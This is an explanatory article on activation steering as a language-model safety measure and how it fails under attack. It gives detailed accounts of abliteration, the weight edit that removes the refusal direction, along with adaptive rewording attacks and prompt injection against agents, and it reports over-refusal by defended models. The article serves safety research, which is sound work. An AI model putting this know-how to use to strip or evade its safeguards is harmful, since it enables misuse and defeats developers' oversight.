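# How well steering-based safety measures for language models withstand attack

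## How activation steering works and what attackers can do

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it, by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Usually, an engineer works out one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, and code adds it to the activations each time the model processes a token (a word or part of one). Depending on the vector, the model may refuse more requests, answer more truthfully or stay closer to its normal assistant manner. Steering is attractive as a safety measure because it takes little compute and a developer can turn it up, down or off for each product.

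A safety measure also has to withstand people who try to bypass or remove it. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests has to keep working when a user repeatedly rewords a request, when a customer retrains the model, and perhaps when a stranger downloads the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and edits them. Whether it does depends on exactly how the vector changes the activations and which parts of the system the attacker can access.

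### The residual stream and the steering vector

Current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these layers as sharing a channel, the residual stream, which holds a vector at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a numerical code for the word, and each layer reads it and adds its own output to it. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

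Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an injected vector stays there for all later layers to read unless one of them writes its negative. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So anyone looking for refusal or honesty in the stream looks for a direction, which may involve thousands of coordinates.

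The standard way to find one is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a small set of harmful instructions and a small set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, and the harmful prompts averaged (3, 5) and the harmless ones (0, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), a unit vector in the same direction. In a real model, the same calculation gives a candidate for each layer and several token positions, and Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates to pick the one that controlled refusal best. They call it the refusal direction, and in their experiments it could both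 produce and remove refusals.

### Four edits

Let h be the residual stream vector at one token position and r a unit vector. The component of h along r is the dot product r·h, which measures how far h extends in the direction of r. For h = (2, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Each of the basic edits changes this component and leaves the part of h perpendicular to r unchanged.

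| Edit | Formula | Result for h = (2, 3) | Component afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | h′ = h + αr | α = 2 gives (3.2, 4.6) | 5.6 |
| Ablate | h′ = h − (r·h)r | (−0.16, 0.12) | 0 |
| Clamp to c | h′ = h + (c − r·h)r | c = 1 gives (0.44, 0.92) | 1 |
| Cap from below at τ | h′ = h − min(r·h − τ, 0)r | τ = 5 gives (2.84, 4.12); τ = 1 changes nothing | 5; 3.6 |

Defenders mostly add the refusal direction, r, to the model's activations, which pushes the model towards refusing. Subtracting r pushes it away from refusing. Directional ablation is the natural edit for attackers because it deletes whatever the model has written along r. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights so that no layer writes along r has exactly the same effect. Using this weight change to remove refusal permanently is usually called abliteration.

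Capping is the newest of the four. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sets a floor on the component along the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. The edit raises a component that is below the floor to the floor, and otherwise changes nothing. The floor is the 25th percentile of the components measured over 912,000 sampled responses, about where ordinary assistant answers lie. Capping had useful effects only when applied at several neighbouring layers at once. Swapping min for max in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling. A ceiling of 1 would take (2, 3) to (0.44, 0.92), the same result as clamping to 1.

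*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set on English text do not carry over to other languages. If a language's ordinary answers lie below the English floor, the cap edits conversations that needed no editing. If they lie well above it, a persona can drift further before the cap acts.

The choice between adding and capping matters more under attack than on ordinary prompts. Addition shifts the component along r by a fixed amount, wherever the prompt has put it. If an attack prompt lowers the component from 3.6 to 0, adding 2r raises it only to 2, still below its value without attack or steering. Capping with a floor of 3.6 brings it back to 3.6 however far the prompt lowered it. But both edits change only the component along r, so neither stops a prompt that gets the model to comply by changing its activations in other directions.

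### Sparse autoencoders and feature clamping

To compute a difference in means, someone has to choose a concept beforehand and write prompts for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given a concept. The autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train on a finished model's activations to split each activation vector into a few recognisable pieces and rebuild the vector from them.

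Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The first layer, the encoder, computes one number for each feature i from the activation vector x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for that feature, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, with a constant vector b:

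x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for using features:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The penalty, weighted by λ, drives most features to zero on any given token. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but in all three autoencoders fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many of the features that Templeton and colleagues inspected had a clear subject, such as errors in computer code or the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

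Feature clamping means overwriting fᵢ(x) with a chosen value c and decoding again. Templeton and colleagues then add back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that the model loses nothing else in the process. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, define the operation the same way, treat the add-back as optional, and used it in their own experiments on refusal. With the error restored, every other term cancels and the edit comes down to

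x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Feature clamping resembles the clamp in the table, but the two can give different results. Setting a component measures and changes the activation vector along the same direction. Feature clamping measures with the encoder's weights and changes the vector along the decoder's direction, which can differ. For example, with an encoder weight of (1, 0), a constant of −0.5 and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8), the feature's activation on the vector (2, 3) is 1.5. Clamping it to 1 moves the vector to (1.7, 2.6), whose component along the decoder direction is still 3.1. Setting that component to 1 would have given (0.44, 0.92).

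Clamping a refusal feature to zero is different from ablating the refusal direction. If the feature is already inactive, clamping it to zero changes nothing, even though other features with overlapping directions may have added a good deal to the residual stream along the refusal direction. Ablation would remove those contributions. A defender who clamps a refusal feature to a high value changes the activations a lot when the feature is inactive and only a little when it is already active, which is closer to capping than to plain addition.

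Clamping a feature is useful only within a limited range of values. Templeton and colleagues measured clamp values in multiples of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data, and found that interesting effects typically needed values outside the feature's normal range. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. At a hundred times, features typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They also compared seven successful features with steering vectors made from one or two examples of the same concept. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and did nothing useful in the other five. Features therefore worked better when examples were very scarce, though Templeton and colleagues tuned the vectors by hand and expected the gap might close with more data.

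### What each attacker can reach

A company that steers a model on its own servers normally uses a hook, a piece of code that changes the activations at a chosen layer before the next layer runs. The hook is part of the serving software, not the weights or the prompt, so whether an attacker can tamper with it depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Attacker | What they control | Can they reach the edit? | What they can still attack |
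|---|---|---|---|
| User with text access | The prompt | No | The activations that enter the hook, and what later layers do with its output |
| Someone who plants data for an agent | A web page, an email, a file | No | The same, without needing an account |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Training examples, then prompts | No, but they change the weights around it | Whether the old vector still has its old effect |
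| Holder of the weights | Everything | Yes | They can run the model without the hook |

Steering is best suited to defending against attackers who can only send text. They cannot subtract the vector or read the activations, so they have to find prompts that steering fails to handle. They also cannot easily turn steering against the service, because using feature steering to amplify harmful behaviour requires direct access to the weights, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. The company can combine steering with other defences. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists input filters, rate limits, monitoring and the power to revoke access.

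Agents, which are models that use tools to do things like read web pages or send messages, give attackers a second way in. Someone who controls a page the agent reads can hide instructions there, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker still cannot tamper with the hook, but the planted request may look innocent. For example, "Forward this file" is harmful only because of who is asking and whose file it is. There is no obvious reason to expect a refusal direction derived from plainly harmful instructions to respond to such a request, so a safeguard that works well against a user's jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) could work badly against prompt injection.

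With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. The company still controls the hook that adds the steering vector, but the vector was computed from the old weights. If training changes how the model represents harmful requests, or makes later layers stop using that representation, adding the same vector will have less effect. The company could recompute the vector after each training run, but it would be measuring a model that the attacker had shaped by choosing the training examples.

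The hook does not stop a white-box attacker, who can read and change the weights and activations, because the attacker runs the model and need not install it. Arditi and colleagues met the same issue with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. Anyone who has the weights can leave the system prompt out, and for one Llama-2 model with its refusal direction ablated, leaving it out raised the attack success rate from 22.6% to 79.9%. It made little difference for the Qwen models. A developer could instead build the steering into the published weights, but a fixed added vector is a constant term in one layer, which an attacker can find and subtract. Brugere and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing time to try. Protecting open weights with vectors means changing the model so that refusal is hard to remove, which is much harder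 than adding a vector at run time.

### Static and adaptive attacks

An attack is static if the attacker fixed it in advance without regard to the defence, and adaptive if the attacker designed or optimised it against that particular defence. Most headline results for steering come from static tests because these are easy to run. The tester only has to try a published collection of jailbreak prompts with the steering vector switched on and count how many succeed.

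Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 combinations of persona-based jailbreaks and harmful questions. It cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on the benchmarks they used, a strong result for such a light edit. However, this was the best of many settings they tried, and nobody had written the prompts with capping in mind. An attacker who knew about capping would look for prompts that work while the model stays in its assistant persona, and the experiment does not measure how hard those are to find.

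Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, ran an adaptive attack using only text. They held the steering vector fixed and searched for rewordings of each test question that kept its meaning but made the steered answer as unlikely as possible. Across five models, the rate at which the vector still pushed in the intended direction fell by as much as 64%. The questions were yes-or-no items about a model's persona, so the result is little direct evidence about refusal. The search also had access to the model's answer probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

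Their figures for the model's confidence need more careful interpretation. On one persona, the largest model gave the target answer a probability of 0.94 without steering, 0.93 with a difference-in-means vector and 0.14 after rewording. The vector had not raised the probability before the rewording, so the drop mainly reflects a change in the model's own answer.

Security engineers agree that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works. In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same standard applies to defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports this, reporting that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

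Steering has no obvious equivalent of the key. Users of a hosted service never see the steering vector, but if the model's weights are public, anyone can compute a similar vector from their own harmful and harmless prompts and practise attacks on their own steered copy. Keeping the vector secret helps more when the weights are also private, though it still doesn't stop a patient user from learning by trial and error.

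Adaptive attacks also vary in strength, so a paper can accurately report that a defence survived one without having tested the most capable attacker. Brugere and colleagues let their attacker recompute the refusal direction on the defended model and choose where to remove it. They did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defence, which they list as a limitation.

### Reading an attack success rate

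The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden behaviour. A model can have a low rate because it refuses every request, answers off topic or produces gibberish, but those responses are also useless to legitimate users.

Brugere and colleagues found this happening in published defences, including three that would look like the best available if ranked by harm alone. On a small Llama model, one defence cut measured harm under attack to 0.003 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the defended model refused 86% of harmless requests. Another reached 0.007 on a Gemma model, but only 17% of responses answered the question. A third scored 0.011 on a Mistral model, but only 62% of its responses were coherent.

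The remedy is to measure several things at once. Over-refusal is the rate at which the model turns down harmless requests. Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness the share that answer what was asked. Capability usually means accuracy on a standard test such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects. Brugere and colleagues combine them by multiplication:

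score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU ÷ MMLU of the undefended model)

Because the formula takes the minimum, good grammar cannot make up for blanket refusal. The Llama defence with 0.003 harm can score at most 0.997 × 0.14, or about 0.14, and it scored 0.087. The undefended model scored 0.376. Any such formula reflects a judgement about how much usefulness to give up for safety, and a bank and a chemistry tutor might reasonably weight the parts differently.

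Capability should be measured separately from refusals, because steering can damage it without making the model refuse. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on grade-school maths problems dropped from 82.5% to 35.6% at their stronger setting. They checked the benchmark answers for refusals and found none, so the drop came from worse arithmetic.

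An attack's measured success also depends on how researchers detect refusal. The simplest method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used it but warned that it does not measure whether an answer is coherent or harmful, so they added a second model to judge the content. Without that check, nonsense that contains none of these phrases counts as a successful attack, which makes the attack look stronger than it was.

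Finally, averaging over attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. Brugere and colleagues therefore compute their score twice, once with the mean harm over five attacks and once with the harm from the most successful attack. Scores were on average 36% lower with the worst case than with the mean.

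## Removing refusal by ablating one direction

Someone who downloads a model can leave out any steering hook, but the model will still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can remove those trained refusals too, using only the refusal direction and a small change to the weights. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that a single direction in each model's residual stream controlled refusal.

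### Testing the direction both ways

The researchers needed only about 320 prompts per model, half of them harmful and half harmless. They used most of these to compute the two averages, measuring activations between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer, and the rest to choose among the candidate directions. A good candidate stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible.

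Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, then gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unedited models refused nearly all of the instructions. With the direction ablated, the models refused far fewer and gave answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe.

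To test whether the direction is enough by itself to cause refusal, the researchers added it while giving the models 100 harmless instructions. The models normally answered these instructions, but with the direction added they began refusing them. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. This matters for defenders because adding the direction strengthens refusal of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

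The two tests support the paper's claim that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, with some limits. The researchers had chosen the direction because it did well on similar tests with different prompts, and they describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find it. They also say they do not know what the direction represents. It could stand for "harm" or "danger", with refusal following from that. Other directions may also switch refusal off, which is why later researchers have proposed accounts of refusal with several dimensions.

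A smaller experiment links the refusal direction to attacks that use only text. Appending certain strings of apparent nonsense to a harmful request can make a model comply. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string, which worked on Qwen 1.8B, lowered the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts. A random string of the same length left the component high. With the adversarial string, the parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the string. The experiment covered only one string on one small model, but it suggests that a prompt can sometimes suppress the same signal that a white-box attacker deletes.

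### Making the edit permanent

Ablating the direction at run time requires a hook, so an attacker sharing an unrestricted model would have to share the hook too. Changing the weights removes the need for a hook and gives identical results, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

Write P for the operation that removes the component along the unit vector r:

Px = x − (r·x)r

Applying P to a sum is the same as applying it to each term and adding the results. Applying P a second time changes nothing, because the first application removes everything along r.

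Now take any block of the transformer. It reads the residual stream x, computes some internal vector a from it, and adds Wa + b to the stream, where W is the block's output matrix and b a constant. With run-time ablation, the stream after this step is

P(x + Wa + b) = Px + PWa + Pb

The hook has already cleaned x, so Px = x, and the result is

x + (PW)a + Pb

A model with no hook, but with PW in place of W and Pb in place of b, would produce the same vector. The attacker edits the token embeddings in the same way, so both models start from the same stream. The first block then computes the same a in both, the second block receives the same stream, and so on up to the last layer. The two models therefore give the same output for every prompt.

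The attacker applies P to each column of each matrix that writes to the stream. With r = (0.6, 0.8), a column (2, 3) becomes (−0.16, 0.12), as the activation vector did in the earlier ablation example.

The argument assumes that the matrix's output is added directly to the stream. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that some newer models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, first rescale each block's output coordinate by coordinate. Suppose the edited output is (−0.16, 0.12), which has no component along r, and the model multiplies its coordinates by 1 and 2. The stream then receives (−0.16, 0.24), whose component along r is 0.096. Because rescaling can reintroduce a component along the refusal direction, the weight edit is weaker than run-time ablation would be.

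Where the equivalence holds, nobody can recover the old matrix from the new one, because P discards information. Restoring refusal requires the original file or retraining. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs on the same software. Arditi and colleagues report that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 of computing. Earlier attacks fine-tuned the model on examples of harmful answers, whereas this one uses harmful requests but needs no harmful answers or training.

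The paper's figures for the edited weights come from 159 requests in HarmBench, a standard test of attacks. A classifier labeled each attempt as a success or failure. The entries below are attack success rates.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, with the default system prompt | Edited, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
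| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

On the Qwen models, one edit worked about as well as an attack that optimises a separate string for every request. The Llama-2 models look robust only in the third column. The last column is the fairer measure of how well their trained refusals withstand attack, because an attacker who has the weights can drop the system prompt.

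Arditi and colleagues argued that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already strip out the safeguards. That was reasonable for an attacker with some skill, but an attacker without any can now download a model that somebody else has edited. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 forum post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and that some have millions of downloads. Some of these models may be copies of the same edit, so the number of distinct models may be much lower.

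### Models that reason before answering

The chat models in the 2024 experiments started their answers immediately, so they had to choose whether to refuse or comply at the end of the prompt. Reasoning models first write out their working in a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi asked whether this makes refusal harder to remove with a single edit.

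The researchers first checked whether the chain of thought affects refusal at all. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five chains of thought and then up to five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the models were making at least some of their refusal decisions while writing the chain of thought. In one small model trained to imitate a larger one's output, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused.

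The team then computed a refusal direction for each of four open models by contrasting prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. The 2024 work had contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. In one version, the team averaged activations over the chain of thought, and in the other, over the end of the prompt. The table gives the share of responses that counted as refusals on 487 prompts kept aside for testing.

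| Model | Unedited | Ablated, end-of-prompt version | Ablated, chain-of-thought version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules before answering, but the model's refusal rate still fell from 93.4% to 3.5% after ablation.

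A harder test used 24 prompts that all four models always refused. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the better version of the edit raised the average to 0.89 on the Llama-based model but only 0.56 on GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation works less reliably on these models than on ordinary chat models. However, the edit did remove GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, but it also damaged the model, which lowered the average. About 40% of its responses never finished, often because the reasoning looped or turned into gibberish, and the scoring counted those as zero. Nearly all the responses that did finish were highly compliant.

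The two versions of the direction were quite different, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models. The team used some of the test prompts to choose where to compute each direction, so the edit may look slightly more effective than it would on entirely new prompts.

### Whether newer releases resist better

If developers were learning to train refusals that survive ablation, newer models should be harder to edit. The developer of a rival editing method reported that direction-based removal increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. The models in the four main pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was a smaller Qwen pair.

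For every model, an automated search tried a fixed number of variations of each edit, and Young kept the one that left the fewest refusals without shifting the model's first word on harmless prompts beyond a set limit. The direction-based edits estimate one or several refusal directions and remove them from the weights. The optimisation-based edit adjusts the weight matrices until their outputs on harmful prompts resemble their outputs on harmless ones, without estimating a direction. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used.

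The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more. The third column is the average over the direction-based edits.

| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
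| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

These results do not support the claim that refusal is getting harder to remove. In the four main pairs, no newer model kept more refusal than its predecessor after every edit, and the two kinds of edit often differed in which model kept more. The newer Gemma kept slightly more refusal than its predecessor after direction-based edits, but the optimisation-based edit cut its refusal rate to 0.6%. The pattern was reversed for Qwen, where the newer model kept more refusal after the optimisation-based edit. The newer Mistral refused far more than the older one before editing but about as much afterwards, so its higher starting rate did not protect it.

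The two OLMo models refused equally often before editing, but after direction-based edits the newer one kept 37 points more refusal. With one of those edits, the older model refused 3.6% of the prompts and the newer one 65.0%. Averaged over the four main pairs, newer models kept 12.8 points more refusal after direction-based edits, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5. That interval is too wide to conclude that ease of editing is unchanged, since newer models could be much harder to edit or somewhat easier.

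Some of the spread is noise from the search. When Young repeated the search on the small pair with different random choices, the refusal rates moved by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point difference after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When noise of this size is allowed for under two different assumptions, only the OLMo increase is clearly above zero under both.

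The results also depended on the choice of prompts. On 200 requests for malicious code, direction-based edits left the newer Gemma refusing 49.3 points more than the older one. On the other 772 prompts, which came from public test sets, it refused 6.8 points less. Testers who each used only one of these collections would have confidently reached opposite conclusions about which model refused more after the edits.

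Even the OLMo result comes from a limited search. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had already published. A published edit of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for the best edit in the study. One of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0%. Neither published edit lowered average ability by more than about a point. The refusals that remained in the study were therefore ones that a fixed amount of effort failed to remove, and people willing to put in more effort, or to change the model further, had already removed most of them.

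The pairs also differ in ways unrelated to safety training. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models rescale their blocks' outputs, so some of the refusal direction returns after an ordinary edit. When Young corrected one edit for this, refusals fell by a further 19.9 points on the newer Gemma and 7.5 on the newer OLMo. Some apparent resistance can therefore be an unintended effect of architecture, which attackers can correct for once it is known. But the correction explains only a small part of the OLMo difference, and nobody has yet shown what caused the rest.

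### What the edit costs the model

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal did almost no damage to the models' other abilities, which leaves an attacker with a usable model. In the largest model of each family, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points on MMLU and by between −0.7 and +1.5 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with all five models dropping by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model might well have declined to discuss before, so the drop may be due more to reduced caution than to lost knowledge.

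Later results are less uniform. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tried four publicly available programs on sixteen models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, and measured ability before and after editing on three of the models. The biggest loss was in maths. Yi-1.5-9B solved 70.9% of the GSM8K problems before editing and 52.1% after editing by a program that searches automatically for the best edit, a drop far larger than measurement error. After editing by a simpler program that makes a single pass, it solved 72.4%, a gain within measurement error.

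Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some mechanisms. This is less convincing because the simpler program edited the same model and left its arithmetic intact. But the comparison did not match the programs on how much refusal each removed, so the simpler program may have preserved more ability only because it removed less refusal. The results come from single runs on three models, so the safest interpretation is that the loss of ability depends heavily on the particular edit and model. Among eight models edited by the searching program, those that kept the most refusals also tended to have the most disturbed predictions on harmless prompts. Attacking a resistant model may therefore reduce its quality more, as well as take more effort.

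In a 2026 study of newer releases, Young found moderate losses in ability. Across 42 edited models, the average change over five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. The exception was the correction for rescaled outputs, which lowered the newer Gemma's average by 21.4 points and the older OLMo's by 8.1. Young also found that the usual safeguard against damage, a limit on how far the edit may shift the model's first word, did not predict how much ability a model lost. A measure over whole answers predicted it better.

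Ablation lowered benchmark scores more in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four of them on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and scores typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. One possible explanation is that a small disturbance at every token has more chances to cause an error over a long chain of thought. Young tested newer releases with reasoning switched off, so those results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

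### Willing and able

Ablation makes a model answer requests it would have refused but doesn't add to its knowledge, so a low refusal rate can overstate the danger. In the four main pairs of the 2026 study, a second classifier judged only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. Even the answers it judged harmful may contain instructions that don't work.

Young cites two earlier studies that measured competence more directly. In one, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their success rate depended on their size. Removing refusals doesn't make a weak model capable, so abliteration becomes more dangerous as developers release more capable models.

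In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (December 2026), Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues tested the weight edit on more capable models working as agents, whereas earlier tests had used single answers. They edited four families of open models with different architectures and ran them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The models refused between 29% and 85% of the tasks before the edit and between 0% and 3% after it. The edited GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model that fell into loops in the reasoning experiments, completed up to 73% of the harmful tasks.

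A completion rate is stronger evidence than a refusal rate because the agent has to do the task as well as agree to it. The edited models also largely kept their general knowledge, their accuracy in calling software functions and their knowledge of hazardous procedures. The losses on hard reasoning tests don't necessarily contradict this, because the tests measured different abilities, and a model can get worse at competition maths and still use tools competently.

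Siu and colleagues also tested the edited agents against prompt injection. Agents from three of the four families still resisted it after the edit, so those models apparently relied on something other than the refusal direction to ignore planted instructions.

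## How many directions carry refusal

Ablating one direction removes so much refusal that people often say refusal "is" a single direction. That statement combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Experiment that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control: adding one direction is enough to cause refusal | Add it on harmless prompts | The model still answers |
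| Removal: deleting one direction is enough to stop refusal | Ablate it on harmful prompts | The model still refuses |
| Exclusivity: the model represents refusal nowhere else | Search for other directions | Other directions also control refusal |

Arditi and colleagues tested whether adding a direction causes refusal and whether removing it prevents refusal. A toy model shows why a direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that carries refusal. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, x and y, and the model refuses whenever x + y is more than 3. Harmful prompts produce (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0). Adding 4 to x on a harmless prompt gives (4, 0), so the model refuses. Deleting x on a harmful prompt leaves (0, 2), so it complies. The x direction passes both tests, but so do the y direction and the diagonal between them, which is what a difference in means would find.

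Whether the removal claim holds depends on how far the signal exceeds the threshold for refusal. If the toy model refused whenever x + y was more than 1, deleting x would leave a total of 2 and the model would still refuse, but deleting the diagonal would still stop the refusal.

### Control and removal in real models

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour t-dimensional if adding directions to an edit improves control up to t directions but no further. To measure this for refusal, they used three statistical methods to build sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They counted a response as a success only if it was coherent.

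For refusals that come from safety training, one direction worked nearly as well as five on both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three methods found a direction that worked on Qwen, and two of them did on Llama. So control and removal held in these models, but exclusivity failed.

However, ablating the safety directions did little to stop refusals when a prompt told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Wang and colleagues then computed new directions by contrasting refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Ablating five of these also had little effect on Llama, and it made Qwen's answers incoherent. This may be partly because they measured activations at the end of finished answers, whereas the edit has to act before the model starts to refuse. Still, a direction can evidently control safety refusals without controlling every refusal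 the model can produce.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that ablating one direction eliminated refusal of harmful prompts in two models but not in a third. The refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero on OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues found one direction sufficient on the same Llama model. The results may differ because Reblitz-Richardson changed the weights of a single layer, while Wang and colleagues ablated across many. Whether one direction is enough may therefore depend on how it is removed.

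### Cones and independent directions

A difference in means gives only one direction, so it can't show how many others would work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it so that adding it caused refusals, ablating it stopped them, and ablating it on harmless prompts changed the answers as little as possible.

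They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N, a cone is the set of all sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In the toy model, the directions between the x and y axes form a two-dimensional cone, and all of them pass both tests. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, checking each by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. The weakest directions got worse as the cones grew, although larger Qwen models supported larger cones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell off sharply beyond four dimensions.

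Cones are weaker evidence of separate refusal mechanisms than they might appear. The toy model's decision depends on a single sum, x + y, but the model still has a cone because any direction that overlaps enough with that sum can change the decision.

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether refusal directions operate independently. Within one layer, ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged, but later layers compute their outputs from the edited residual stream. The team found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

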